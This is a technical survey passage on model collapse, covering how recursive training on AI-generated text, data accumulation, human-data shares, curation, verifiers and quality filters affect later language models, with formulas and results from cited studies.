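The result changes if learners always choose the most probable language instead of picking one at random. In the example with A and B, a pupil who hears a word typical of B then always chooses B, so the two languages end up equally common even though everyone starts out favouring A. If the learners were 95 percent confident in A, one word would never change their minds, and everyone would speak A. Griffiths and Kalish found that the outcome for such learners depends on both the prior and how much information each generation passes on.

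It isn't obvious which kind of learner a language model resembles. Training yields one set of parameters, which is not the same as drawing a set at random from a posterior. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses chains of prompts to estimate models' priors, including those about everyday quantities, but warns that neural networks are still far from ideal Bayesian learners. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines whether models' responses to such prompts are random or deterministic, because the method relies on random choice.

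In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested the theory on two 7-billion-parameter models. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the next generation was a fresh copy of the base model fine-tuned on them. One measure was how closely similarity in sentence structure followed similarity in meaning. In runs that started from ordinary text, this measure rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31. In runs that started from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar, it rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33.

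Two very different starting points led to nearly the same result, as the theory predicts. But the models wrote at a temperature of 0.8 and without the least likely words, so these decoding settings must have contributed to the decline. The bias that each generation returned to was also partly human, because the base model had learned it from a huge amount of mostly human text. In this experiment, the models came to imitate the writers of the starting passages less and everything the base model had learned before more. If every generation were trained from scratch, there would be no base model to pull it back towards that bias.

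Human languages have been through countless rounds of iterated learning without shrinking to a single phrase. *AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission* (2024), a letter to *Nature*, compares this process with model collapse. Guo and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who only had to learn and repeat an invented language ended up with a degenerate one. When people also had to use it to communicate, the language stayed expressive, because words that failed to convey the meaning were of no use to them.

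## When recursive training degrades a model and when it does not

In the pure loop, each new dataset displaces the last one, which researchers call replacing data. But on the web, pages from 2015 stay online next to pages that a model wrote last week, and a developer can train on both. Researchers call it accumulating data when developers add new text to what they already have. Much of the dispute over model collapse depends on which of these a study assumes.

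### Replacing and accumulating in small models

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two designs on TinyStories, a collection of short stories at a kindergarten reading level totalling about 470 million tokens. They trained small GPT-2 and Llama 2 networks for one pass over the stories, then had each network write a new collection of the same size. They then trained a fresh network on either the new stories alone or the new stories plus all the earlier ones, and repeated the cycle. The table gives the average loss per token on test stories from the original collection.

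| Model | First model | Fourth model, accumulating | Fourth model, replacing | Tenth model, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, writing at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | – |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | – |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

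When each round's generated text replaced the earlier training data, GPT-2's perplexity tripled from 6 to 18 in ten rounds at the normal sampling temperature. It reached about 19,000 at a temperature of 0.3, which sharpens the probabilities again in every generation. By the eighth round, the largest Llama model was producing made-up words such as "possibilitant". Adding the generated text to the earlier data instead prevented the decline at every model size and at both temperatures.

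Accumulation also gives later models more text, which could explain the difference on its own. To check, Gerstgrasser and colleagues grew the replacement data at the same pace. The fourth GPT-2 then trained on four times as much text as the first, all of it newly generated, and had a loss of 2.18. The amount of text therefore explains about a third of the gap between 2.39 and 1.74, and keeping the older stories explains the rest.

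The first model is a weak baseline for judging this improvement, because one pass over the training text leaves these networks undertrained. In a test on a fifth of the stories, three rounds of accumulating generated text lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, but training the first model for three passes over the original stories instead of one lowered it to 1.99.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original TinyStories, so the experiment tests how well small models preserve the output of larger models rather than human writing. The stories are simple and regular, with a much smaller share of unusual text than a web crawl.

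Other kinds of data gave similar results, though accumulation did not fully protect image networks. A network that generates the shapes of drug molecules got worse under replacement, mostly in the first round, and held steady under accumulation. Image networks trained on photographs of faces eventually generated only a single face under replacement. Under accumulation their loss still rose slowly, and glasses and accessories disappeared from the faces they generated, although the networks could still reproduce a given photograph of someone wearing glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier image experiment in which performance declined quickly despite accumulation. That decline seems to have occurred only when each round added twice as many generated images as the whole collection already held.

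### Why the error stays bounded

Linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of d input variables, is simple enough to show why the designs differ. The first model estimates the weights from T human examples, which contain random noise. It then labels T examples for its successor, adding fresh noise of the same size to the labels. Let e(t) be the error in model t's estimate of one weight, and let ε(t) be the error that the noise in the t-th batch of T examples causes.

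Under replacement, the new batch is centred on the last model's estimate, so the old error stays and a new one joins it:

e(t) = e(t − 1) + ε(t)

Under accumulation, the t − 1 older batches together point to the last estimate, and only the new batch adds noise:

e(t) = [(t − 1) × e(t − 1) + e(t − 1) + ε(t)] / t = e(t − 1) + ε(t)/t

When errors are independent, their expected squares add. If the first model's expected squared error is one unit, the total after t rounds is t units under replacement and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t² units under accumulation. The accumulation total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

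| Training data | Error after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 10 | 100 | Grows without limit |
| Replace, with datasets as large as under accumulation | 2.93 | 5.19 | Grows without limit, but slowly |
| Accumulate | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.645 |
| Human data only, in the same total amount | About 0.1 | About 0.01 | 0 |

By the tenth round, only a tenth of the accumulated data is human, and the share keeps falling towards zero. The error stays bounded because each model's mistakes become a smaller part of the data as it grows.

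The last row assumes that each batch is much larger than the number of inputs. With accumulation, the final model trains on ten times as much data as the first, yet its error is 55 percent higher. Ten batches of human data would have cut the error by 90 percent. Accumulation doesn't improve the model because generated examples contain no information about the true weights beyond what the human batch supplied.

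### A steady share of human text

People keep writing, so a realistic loop also includes some new human text in each round. Take the bell curve again, with replacement, but let a share r of each generation's n numbers come from people. The new estimate of the mean is then an average in which the human part points to the true mean and the generated part points to the previous model's estimate. Any error in that estimate passes on with a weight of 1 − r. Sampling adds a new variance v = σ²/n, provided that there is enough human data to keep the generated numbers about as spread out as the human ones. The variance V of the estimated mean therefore follows

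V(t + 1) = (1 − r)² × V(t) + v

and settles where the two sides are equal:

V = v / (1 − (1 − r)²)

If human data makes up 10 percent of each generation's training data, the variance settles at about 5 times its one-generation value. If the share is 1 percent, it settles at about 50 times that value. Without human data, the variance grows by the one-generation value every generation, without limit.

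The denominator equals r(2 − r), so a model in this loop is as accurate as one trained on nearly 2rn human numbers alone, about twice as many as it received in its own round. The generated numbers make up the difference because they preserve part of what earlier models learned from human data that is now gone.

A small share of human data takes many generations to make much difference. After ten generations, the variance is 4.6 times v with a 10 percent share and 9.2 times v with a 1 percent share, which is only slightly below the 10 times v reached without any human data.

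Human text also lets lost phrases return, which cannot happen in the pure loop. Suppose people write 100 of the 1,000 phrases in each generation. A phrase that people use once in a thousand times then has a 9.5 percent chance of reappearing in each generation after it drops out, so it returns after ten or eleven generations on average.

Low temperatures are a harder problem. If every model in the football example writes at a temperature of 0.5, the word "defeat" disappears when the training data contains no human text. With a 10 percent human share, it settles at 3.1 percent of reports, and with a 50 percent share, at 17 percent, compared with 30 percent in the original. No amount of data at that temperature restores the original rate.

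Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, studied exponential families, a class of simple models that includes the bell curve and the Poisson distribution. They showed that in some of these models, adding one data point from the true distribution in every round can prevent total collapse, where the model gets stuck in a state without variety. This holds however many generated points are in the training data.

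Avoiding that state guarantees little, though. If each round of football reports includes one human report, the formula from Jangjoo and colleagues implies that the share of draws averages 70 percent over time but varies widely, exceeding 95 percent in about a fifth of generations.

### How quickly the human share can shrink

The share of human text in new data may keep falling. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) worked out exactly how fast it can fall in a loop that accumulates data. They again used a bell curve, and the model can't tell human numbers from generated ones. If all batches are the same size and h(t) is the human share of batch t, the estimates converge to the truth if and only if the sum

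h(1)/1 + h(2)/2 + h(3)/3 + …

grows without limit. Each term is roughly the share of the whole pool that the new human data make up. Any constant share passes the test, however small. A share that falls like 1/ln t also passes, but one that falls like 1/√t does not. After a million rounds, those two shares would be about 7 percent and 0.1 percent. When a sequence fails the test, the error doesn't explode. It levels off above zero, as in the linear model.

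The test does not measure how fast the error shrinks. With a constant human share h, fresh human data reduce an old error in the pool by a fraction of about h/t in round t, so the squared error from early mistakes falls like 1/t^(2h). The squared error from ordinary sampling falls like 1/t. The slower of the two determines how fast the total falls, and early mistakes are the slower one when less than half of the new data are human. Above half, generated data do limited harm, and halving the squared error takes about twice as much data, as it would with human data alone. If generated data make up 75 percent of each batch, halving it takes four times as much data. At 90 percent it takes 32 times as much, and at 99 percent about 10¹⁵ times as much.

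Estimates of the AI-written share of new web pages and articles run from about a third to a half, so a crawl of new pages may be near that threshold. But a bell curve is a poor model of a language, and the exact threshold may not carry over. When Turgeman and Tirer trained an image generator in this way, it improved on its first version whenever some of the new pictures were real, but never when all of them were generated. When most of the new pictures were generated, the improvement eventually stopped, which their theory does not predict.

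Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, found a higher minimum ratio of human to generated data than an earlier analysis had implied. The earlier analysis compared distributions by straight-line distance, which becomes tiny when there are many possible outcomes. Two writers who each use 5,000 words equally often, with no word in common, are only 0.02 apart by that measure. With a distance that treats such writers as completely different, the guarantee requires much more human data, especially if some outcomes are rare.

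This ratio is sufficient but not necessary. For the football reports at a temperature of 1, the proof requires about 22 human reports for every generated one, but in the same equations, a model that learns perfectly returns to the 70–30 split with any positive ratio of human to generated reports.

### Models that learn from one another

All of these loops contain a single line of models, whereas a crawl contains text from many companies' models. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) analysed a group of developers who share public data and a pool of generated text, while each also has private data. If one developer has a set of mathematics problems that nobody else has, its model's output passes on some of what it learned from them. The other models can therefore benefit from data they were not trained on, which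 they could not do by training on their own output. However, the models' estimates also move towards one another, making the models more alike.

A model may train on the output of some models but not others. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents these relationships as a network in which arrows show which models train on which others' output. It counts a model as collapsed if its error grows without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. Natural data are a stable source, as is any model that its developer no longer updates.

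For linear regression and a broader class of statistical models, Wu and colleagues proved that a model collapses in two cases: when no chain of training links connects it to a stable source, and when it learns, directly or through other models, from a model with no such connection.

If three models train only on one another, their errors grow without limit and all three collapse. A fourth model that trains on human text plus the output of one of the three also collapses, even if most of its data is human text, because any fixed fraction of those errors also grows without limit. A model trained on no human text can remain stable if all its data comes from one model that learned from a stable source.

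These results describe what happens after infinitely many rounds of training. A closed group is also unlikely among models that train on the open web, because web crawls contain many human-written pages and a lot of text from models that are no longer updated. Specialised fields where real records are private, such as medicine, seem more at risk.

### How a small biased share stops progress

The results so far concern whether errors accumulate over many rounds of training. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model keeps improving as its dataset grows, which developers count on when they pay for more data. In *Strong Model Collapse*, they concluded that larger datasets can stop helping even when only 1 percent of the training data is synthetic.

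The reason is easiest to see with a fixed bias. Suppose that people report draws in 70 percent of matches, that a model reports them in 80 percent, and that the model wrote 1 percent of the corpus. The share of draws in the mixture is

0.99 × 70% + 0.01 × 80% = 70.1%

A larger corpus with the same mixture leads the next model to 70.1 percent more precisely, and never to 70. In linear regression with plenty of data, the corresponding formula is

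error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

where n is the number of examples, p is the synthetic share and c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data is from the true one. Extra data shrink the first term. The second doesn't contain n, so it forms a floor. Giving synthetic examples less weight lowers the floor, but removing it requires reducing their total weight to almost nothing.

But a floor can be very low. If 1 percent of reports are biased, chance errors are larger than the bias until the corpus has about 210,000 reports, and the bias then adds 0.0000024 to the model's loss per report. If the biased model wrote half the corpus, the bias would add 0.0064, more than 2,000 times as much. "Collapse" in this paper means that progress stops, which can happen when the extra loss is too small to notice.

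Dohmatob and colleagues also tested language models on BabiStories, a remake of TinyStories written by the Mixtral model. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on it, had it write new stories from the same openings, and mixed these with the originals in different proportions. Even moderate amounts of the new text slowed the improvement that came with more data. The improvement did not level off, but they expected it to at larger scales, because their synthetic stories were of high quality and the error floor was therefore low. It did level off in small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits.

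When GPT-2 models trained only on synthetic stories, deeper networks did better than shallower ones up to about 10 billion tokens and worse beyond 30 billion. With that much text, a deeper network apparently learns the generator's peculiarities more thoroughly.

These results are consistent with the mathematics of accumulation. The linear model also has an error floor, since its error under accumulation stayed near 1.6 units however much generated data was added. Gerstgrasser and colleagues emphasise that the error stops rising, while Dohmatob and colleagues emphasise that it stops falling. The height of the floor depends on the generator. If the generator's errors come only from sampling, as in the linear model, a larger first dataset reduces them, but it does not remove the bias from a low temperature.

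### When the rare cases are missing

Training text can also limit a model by leaving things out. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that only memorises answers to questions. Each question has one right answer, and a few questions are common while most are rare. The generator's text contains only right answers but omits the rarest questions, because they were missing from its training data or its decoding settings exclude them.

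Let question number i have a frequency proportional to 1/i^β. If the generator trained on n₀ examples and the student trains on n examples from the generator, the student's error is roughly

n^(−c) + n₀^(−c), with c = 1 − 1/β

leaving out constant factors. With β = 1.5, c is one third. A generator that trained on a million examples limits its student to an error of about 1 percent, and a student with a billion examples still gets 1.1 percent wrong. If each generation learns from the one before, the n₀ term appears once for every generation, so the losses add up.

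Here human data end the plateau. The student eventually improves as if it had trained on the human examples alone, since only they contain the rare questions. If 1 percent of the billion examples came from people, the error would fall to about 0.5 percent. In this case the improvement starts only after roughly 100 million examples, because a small human share contains so few rare questions.

The two papers reach different conclusions because one concerns missing answers and the other wrong ones. A model that memorises can learn a missing answer from any source that includes it, but wrong examples continue to bias its estimates. Both problems arise in language models. If the generated text never mentions a person's birthplace, one human-written page can supply it. A rare word's frequency is a proportion, so every generated page without the word lowers it. Dohmatob and colleagues likewise found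 that the late improvement was weaker when answers were probabilistic.

"A Tale of Tails" tested the theory on Llama 2 with Wikipedia text, and on a small network that learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Most pairs of numbers have a small greatest common divisor, so large ones are in the tail of the distribution. A network trained on another network's answers stopped improving early and never learned some of the rarer divisors that a network trained on the original data had learned.

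### Eight meanings of collapse

Whether accumulation avoids model collapse depends on how collapse is defined. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. Many of the papers gave no explicit definition, and in some the definition changed without notice. The table applies each definition to accumulation with no new human data.

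| Definition of collapse | What happens under accumulation |
|---|---|
| Loss on real data rises catastrophically | Did not happen in the small story models |
| Loss rises at all, compared with training on real data alone | Happens in linear regression |
| Loss grows without limit | Cannot happen in linear regression |
| Variety shrinks to zero | The average variance of a bell curve hardly shrinks |
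| Additional data improve the model less than they should | Happens in linear regression |
| Major types of example vanish or blend together | The main types of face survived |
| Rare examples vanish | Glasses and accessories disappeared from generated faces |
| The model produces things absent from the real data | These studies did not measure it |

Two research groups have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph. In 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on real faces plus an accumulating stock of generated ones. A standard measure of the distance between real and generated images doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because quality had declined, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded that collapse had been avoided because the decline had stopped. Both groups described the curve correctly. Calling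 the result safe is reasonable if the worry is that models will become useless, but a developer who expected the next model to be better would not be satisfied with one whose images are twice as far from real ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming results depend on unrealistic conditions, especially deleting every earlier dataset. In practice, developers keep their old data, collect more each time and filter it better. The researchers therefore forecast that loss on real data won't rise catastrophically or without limit. They expect models to lose rare data and some less common types of example, though they can't say how much or how quickly, and they note that minorities often bear the harm. They also think synthetic text may change how much models gain from more data.

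Schaeffer was also a lead author of the TinyStories study, so this judgement comes from one side of the dispute. It is a fair reading of the theory, since accumulating data and keeping a steady share of human text both keep the average error bounded. But their warning about the tail deserves more weight than the reassuring part of the forecast suggests, because most experiments report only average loss, to which rare text contributes little.

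The result also depends on how developers combine old and new data. Few can train on everything, so they may take a sample of fixed size from the growing pool. Vu and colleagues consider this the most realistic design. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the loss appears to stabilise in experiments with this design, but that nobody had proved it must. Sampling also brings back some of the risk to rare text, because a fact that is still in the pool may be left out of the sample.

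### Synthetic text in large-scale pre-training

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models to test the deliberate use of synthetic text. They compared ordinary web text with web pages that a model had rephrased and with textbook-style lessons that a model had written from scratch.

Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, but a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster when the training budget was large. The best share of rephrased text was usually about 30 percent. Lessons alone gave a clearly higher loss on many kinds of text, especially with small budgets. Generators with more than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily produce better training text than generators of that size.

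Kang and colleagues report mixed evidence on collapse. Training on rephrased text caused no decline at foreseeable scales, while mixtures with textbook-style text showed some of the patterns that the theory of collapse predicts. The theory offers a plausible reason for the difference. Rephrasing changes mainly the wording of a page and keeps the names, dates and unusual subjects that its human author included. When a model writes a lesson from scratch, it also determines the content, and it tends to leave out details to which it assigns low probability.

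The study covers a single round of training, in which new models learn from an existing generator's output. It doesn't test what happens when those models generate the next dataset.

Kovač and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, ran a training loop starting from human datasets with different properties and measured how far later generations drifted from the original text. Text with a more varied vocabulary led to larger shifts, while text of higher quality or with a wider range of meanings led to smaller ones. The vocabulary result is consistent with the loss of rare phrases through sampling, because a collection with many rare words can lose more of them in each round.

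The properties of text from one internet domain also had little influence on what the models generated for another, as we would expect of a network that can distinguish its sources. Different parts of the web could therefore change in different ways. For instance, heavily automated product reviews could deteriorate while court judgments stay much the same. In tests on political bias, the human data affected whether the models' initial bias grew or shrank over the generations.

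### Has a released model collapsed?

None of these studies shows that a released language model has collapsed because it trained on earlier models' text. Schaeffer and colleagues base their forecast on developers' practices and small experiments, without testing a released model. Turgeman and Tirer start from the observation that leading generative models keep improving dramatically, even though the web they train on contains more and more generated text.

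That progress is strong evidence that AI text on the web does not soon make new models useless. It is much weaker evidence that models still learn rare text as well as before, because developers changed many other things at the same time. Meta trained the first three versions of Llama on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens. Such an increase could easily hide some loss of obscure facts or unusual styles, and post-training can raise test scores even if a model gets worse at rare text.

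Some developers deliberately rely on synthetic text. Microsoft trained Phi-1.5 on synthetic textbook-style data, along with code and programming questions. A small model can gain a great deal by learning from a stronger one, but a good result after one generation of such training doesn't show what would happen after ten.

A model can pick up ChatGPT's name and refusals and still predict human text as well as before, so traces of ChatGPT in later models don't prove that those models have collapsed.

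A direct test would be to train otherwise identical base models on crawls from different years and compare their losses on human text that predates ChatGPT and appears in none of the crawls. Rare facts, dialects and styles would be scored separately. Researchers would also need versions of the later crawls with as much AI text removed as possible, to separate its effect from that of other changes in the web. Outsiders can't get the answer from commercial models because developers publish too little about their training data. Vu and colleagues searched the technical reports and found named datasets for GPT-3, no information for GPT-4, and little more than "a variety of data sources" for Llama 3.

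## How choosing and labelling text changes what is imitated

In most experiments on recursive training, each model learns from the unfiltered output of the previous one. In practice, people usually select the text first. Chatbot users discard several drafts before posting one, software projects reject code that fails its tests, and model developers filter crawled pages for quality. This selection changes what the next model imitates, even if nobody edits the text.

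### Keeping some texts and not others

Suppose a model writes text x with probability p(x), and a selector keeps a share w(x) of its copies. The texts that remain follow the distribution

p′(x) = p(x) × w(x) / Σ p(y) × w(y)

where the sum runs over all texts. This is the next model's imitation target. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so a strict selector and a lenient one can have the same effect.

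Suppose two phrasings of a sentence start out equally common, and in each round readers keep the first 60 percent of the time and the second 40 percent. Each round then multiplies the odds of the first phrasing by 1.5. Although the readers' preference is mild and never grows, the first phrasing makes up 88 percent of the text after five rounds, when the odds are 7.6 to 1, and 98 percent after ten.

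Sampling at a low temperature would have left these two phrasings equally common, because it strengthens only what is already more common. Selection can make a rare phrasing dominant. A phrasing that starts at 1 percent with the same advantage becomes more common than the other in the twelfth round. But selection can't increase a phrasing that the model never writes, even if readers would have liked it.

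Human text limits the effect if it is added without being selected. If people use the two phrasings equally often and write 10 percent of each training set, the first phrasing's share settles at 87 percent. If they write half, it settles at 59 percent.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, showed that repeated selection of this kind amounts to a standard method of post-training. Their example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. Users pick one to enlarge, and a dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. In their model, a user who sees K candidates picks x with probability

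exp(r(x)) / Σ exp(r(x_k))

where r(x), the reward, measures how much people like x. When K is large, the selection formula applies with w(x) = exp(r(x)), so after t rounds the model's distribution is proportional to

p₀(x) × exp(t × r(x))

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to turn a base model into an assistant, maximises the average reward minus β times the model's divergence from its starting point. The solution is proportional to p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β), where p₀(x) is the original model's probability of producing text x and r(x) is the reward for that text. So t rounds of picking favourites and retraining are equivalent to RLHF with β = 1/t, even if nobody calculates a reward or intends to optimise anything. Each round further reduces the original model's influence.

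The change is slower when users see fewer drafts. With only two to choose from each time, the first phrasing in the example reaches 74 percent after five rounds instead of 88.

Ferbach and colleagues also proved that repeated selection removes the variety it depends on. The average of exp(r) rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of exp(r) across the model's outputs, and this variance falls to zero. The model eventually produces only the best-liked outputs that the first model could produce.

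They tested this with pictures instead of text. In each round, a model trained on ten kinds of small photograph generated 50,000 pictures, and the program used a reward to select 2,500 of them. When the reward was a classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes came to dominate. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever label it chose, the classes still became steadily more uneven, although nobody had chosen a class to favour. Making two thirds of the training data real photographs kept the classes roughly even, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

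This analysis assumes that people's tastes stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets them change along with the model, which adds the risk that tastes drift while variety shrinks. The paper tests the theory on image generators and on GPT-2 trained on news. Real data again helped stabilise the loop, and the paper treats the choice of real data as a way to steer its outcome.

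### Checks from outside the model

Readers may select text they like even if it is wrong. Selecting text with a test or a proof checker favours something that can be verified, and can give the next model information that the model that generated the text lacked.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) measured how much a verifier can add in *Beyond Model Collapse*. They trained a small network on 200,000 five-by-five matrices of numbers to predict each matrix's eigenvalues, a set of numbers that a standard calculation gives exactly. The network then produced up to 50 candidate answers for each new matrix by beam search. The table gives the share of matrices with an answer within the allowed error.

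| Allowed error | Likeliest number at each step | The model's own favourite of 50 | The most accurate of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 66.9% | 65.9% | 90.4% |
| 1% | 20.2% | 19.2% | 60.4% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 22.9% |

With an allowed error of 1 percent, the network's candidates included a good answer three times as often as its top-ranked candidate was good. An outside check could identify the good answers that the network's own probabilities could not.

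A verifier doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, that a share p of the generated answers are wrong, and that the verifier keeps a share φ of the right ones and ψ of the wrong ones. Right answers outnumber wrong ones in what remains if (1 − p)φ > pψ, or

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, the simple classifiers they studied become completely accurate if the share of wrong answers in the unfiltered training data is below a threshold, and completely wrong if it is above. Without a verifier, the threshold is 50 percent. A verifier that keeps every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones raises it to 80 percent.

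A language model sampled at a temperature of 1 has no such sharp threshold, because it reproduces whatever proportions remain in the filtered training text. If half the answers are wrong before the same verifier checks them, a fifth of the answers it keeps are wrong, and the next model learns to give wrong answers a fifth of the time.

In the eigenvalue task, a new network trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the network that generated them, although it had fifty times as many examples. Keeping only correct answers nearly doubled the accuracy. A check that kept all the correct answers and rejected a little under half of the incorrect ones was enough for the new network to match the generator.

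A verifier cannot select an answer that the generator never produces. For about 40 percent of the matrices, none of the 50 candidates was within 1 percent. Verification also changes the mix of problems. If a model solves an easy problem in 90 percent of its attempts and a hard one in 5 percent, there are 18 kept solutions to the easy problem for every one to the hard problem. Developers can correct this by keeping the same number of solutions per problem, but only for problems that the model sometimes solves.

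A test suite also misses some mistakes, as in the earlier example of an agent's code. A proof checker is much stricter, but it only verifies that a proof establishes its formal statement, not that the statement expresses what a mathematician meant or that anyone could follow the proof.

### Models that review their own work

When no outside check exists, a developer may use the model to judge its own output. This helped in a second experiment by Feng and colleagues, although the eigenvalue table suggests that it adds nothing. They trained Llama 2 on an eighth of 307,000 news articles with professionally written summaries, then had it summarise all of the articles. A new model trained on the summaries to which Llama 2 gave the lowest perplexity did better than Llama 2 had. Selecting summaries with Llama 3 worked about as well as selecting them at random, though Llama 3 was the better summariser.

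The results differ because the model chose between answers to the same question in the eigenvalue task, but between pairs of articles and summaries in the news task. Most of the articles were new to the model, so the people who wrote them supplied new information, while the model favoured pairs that were easy to learn from. Selecting by an outside standard still worked much better. When the researchers kept the one-eighth of the summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones, the new model outperformed one trained on all the professional summaries.

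Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, studied self-review over five rounds of training. In each round, a code model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a review rule chose 5,000 of them, and the researchers trained the model further on those. One rule external to the model required that the code compile, and another rejected short or repetitive code. For self-review, the model wrote 20,000 programs and kept a quarter of them, either those with the lowest perplexity or those for which it most strongly preferred the word "good" to "bad".

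The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval+ and then MBPP+. For each model, it shows the outside rule and the form of self-review that scored highest on HumanEval+.

| Model | Before | No review | Outside rule | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1 billion parameters | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
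| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| Code Llama, 7 billion | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

Every model ended far below its starting point under every rule. Self-review gave the best HumanEval+ results for three of the four models, but for two of those three it did worse on MBPP+ than no review. Scores varied from round to round, so gaps of a few points mean little.

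Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs outside verification. Their theory supports this in one case, when a model comes to rate everything it writes equally. Then w(x) is constant and cancels out of the selection formula, so the target is the same as without review. They say the "good" or "bad" test reached this state, but their tables don't show it, because that test always kept exactly a quarter of the programs. The evidence that the perplexity rule approached this state is slightly better, since the share of SantaCoder's programs it passed rose from 17 to 24 percent over the five rounds.

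The outside rules were also too weak to show what verification can do, because neither checked whether a program solved its problem. Compilation didn't guarantee that the code would run. In a sample from SantaCoder's first round, 88 percent of programs under the compilation rule passed an execution test, compared with 55 percent without review, but the test accepted programs that had stopped because a library was missing. Only 12 percent under the compilation rule and 6 percent without review ran without an error.

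In another test, making 5 percent of each round's data fresh and verified did not help. This is not very surprising, since a small share of good data needs many rounds to make much difference, and the other 95 percent still included wrong programs.

### When the selector knows only part of the world

Selecting generated data by comparing it with an outside reference can also cause problems. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers a hospital that generates artificial patient records because it has few real ones and can't share them. The hospital keeps the artificial records that most resemble its own patients, so it throws away records typical of other regions because they look like mistakes.

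Qiao and colleagues proved for a bell curve that this kind of selection destroys variety even if the hospital accumulates data and keeps every real record. Without selection, accumulation leaves the average variance almost unchanged. With selection, each new batch is narrower than the pool it joins. If a batch has only a share 1 − ψ of the pool's variance, adding it as the t-th batch gives

V(t) = V(t − 1) × (1 − ψ/t)

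so the variance shrinks roughly like 1/t^ψ. For example, if the selector keeps the half of the generated numbers nearest to the centre, ψ is 0.86. About 14 percent of the original variance remains after ten rounds, and 2 percent after a hundred.

To remedy this, they propose that several institutions build a common reference without exchanging raw records. This reduced the loss of variety in their experiments, but a group of patients that none of the institutions treats would still be missing. In *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small network to select samples that pull a model's estimates back towards the truth. The network stabilised simple statistical models, but it first needs labelled examples of good data, and biased examples would pull the estimates towards the wrong values.

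### Quality filters for web text

Developers can't check web pages with a compiler, as they can code, so they train classifiers to recognise good ones. DCLM, a project that released an open training corpus in 2024, used an influential classifier, a small, fast program that scores a page by its words and short phrases. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a paper on a later corpus that reuses the classifier, the examples of good text were high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and a collection of instructions and answers called OpenHermes-2.5, much of it written by GPT-4. The examples of poor text were ordinary crawled pages. DCLM's developers kept roughly the top-scoring tenth of the pages.

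Language models influence other filters too. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes how the filters for FineWeb-Edu and Llama 3 were trained on quality scores that earlier Llama models assigned. In each case, a language model's output or scores help set w(x), even for pages that people wrote.

DCLM's pages came from crawls before 2023, so nearly all of them predate ChatGPT. The filter therefore mostly selected pages written by people that resemble GPT-4's answers, such as clear explanations in complete sentences. A model trained on these pages still imitates people, mainly those who already wrote somewhat like a chatbot.

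On a newer crawl, the same filter might also favour pages that a chatbot wrote. Suppose AI wrote 10 percent of the pages, as in the July 2026 crawl, and the filter keeps 10 percent of all pages but 30 percent of the AI-written ones. AI-written pages would then make up 30 percent of the filtered corpus.

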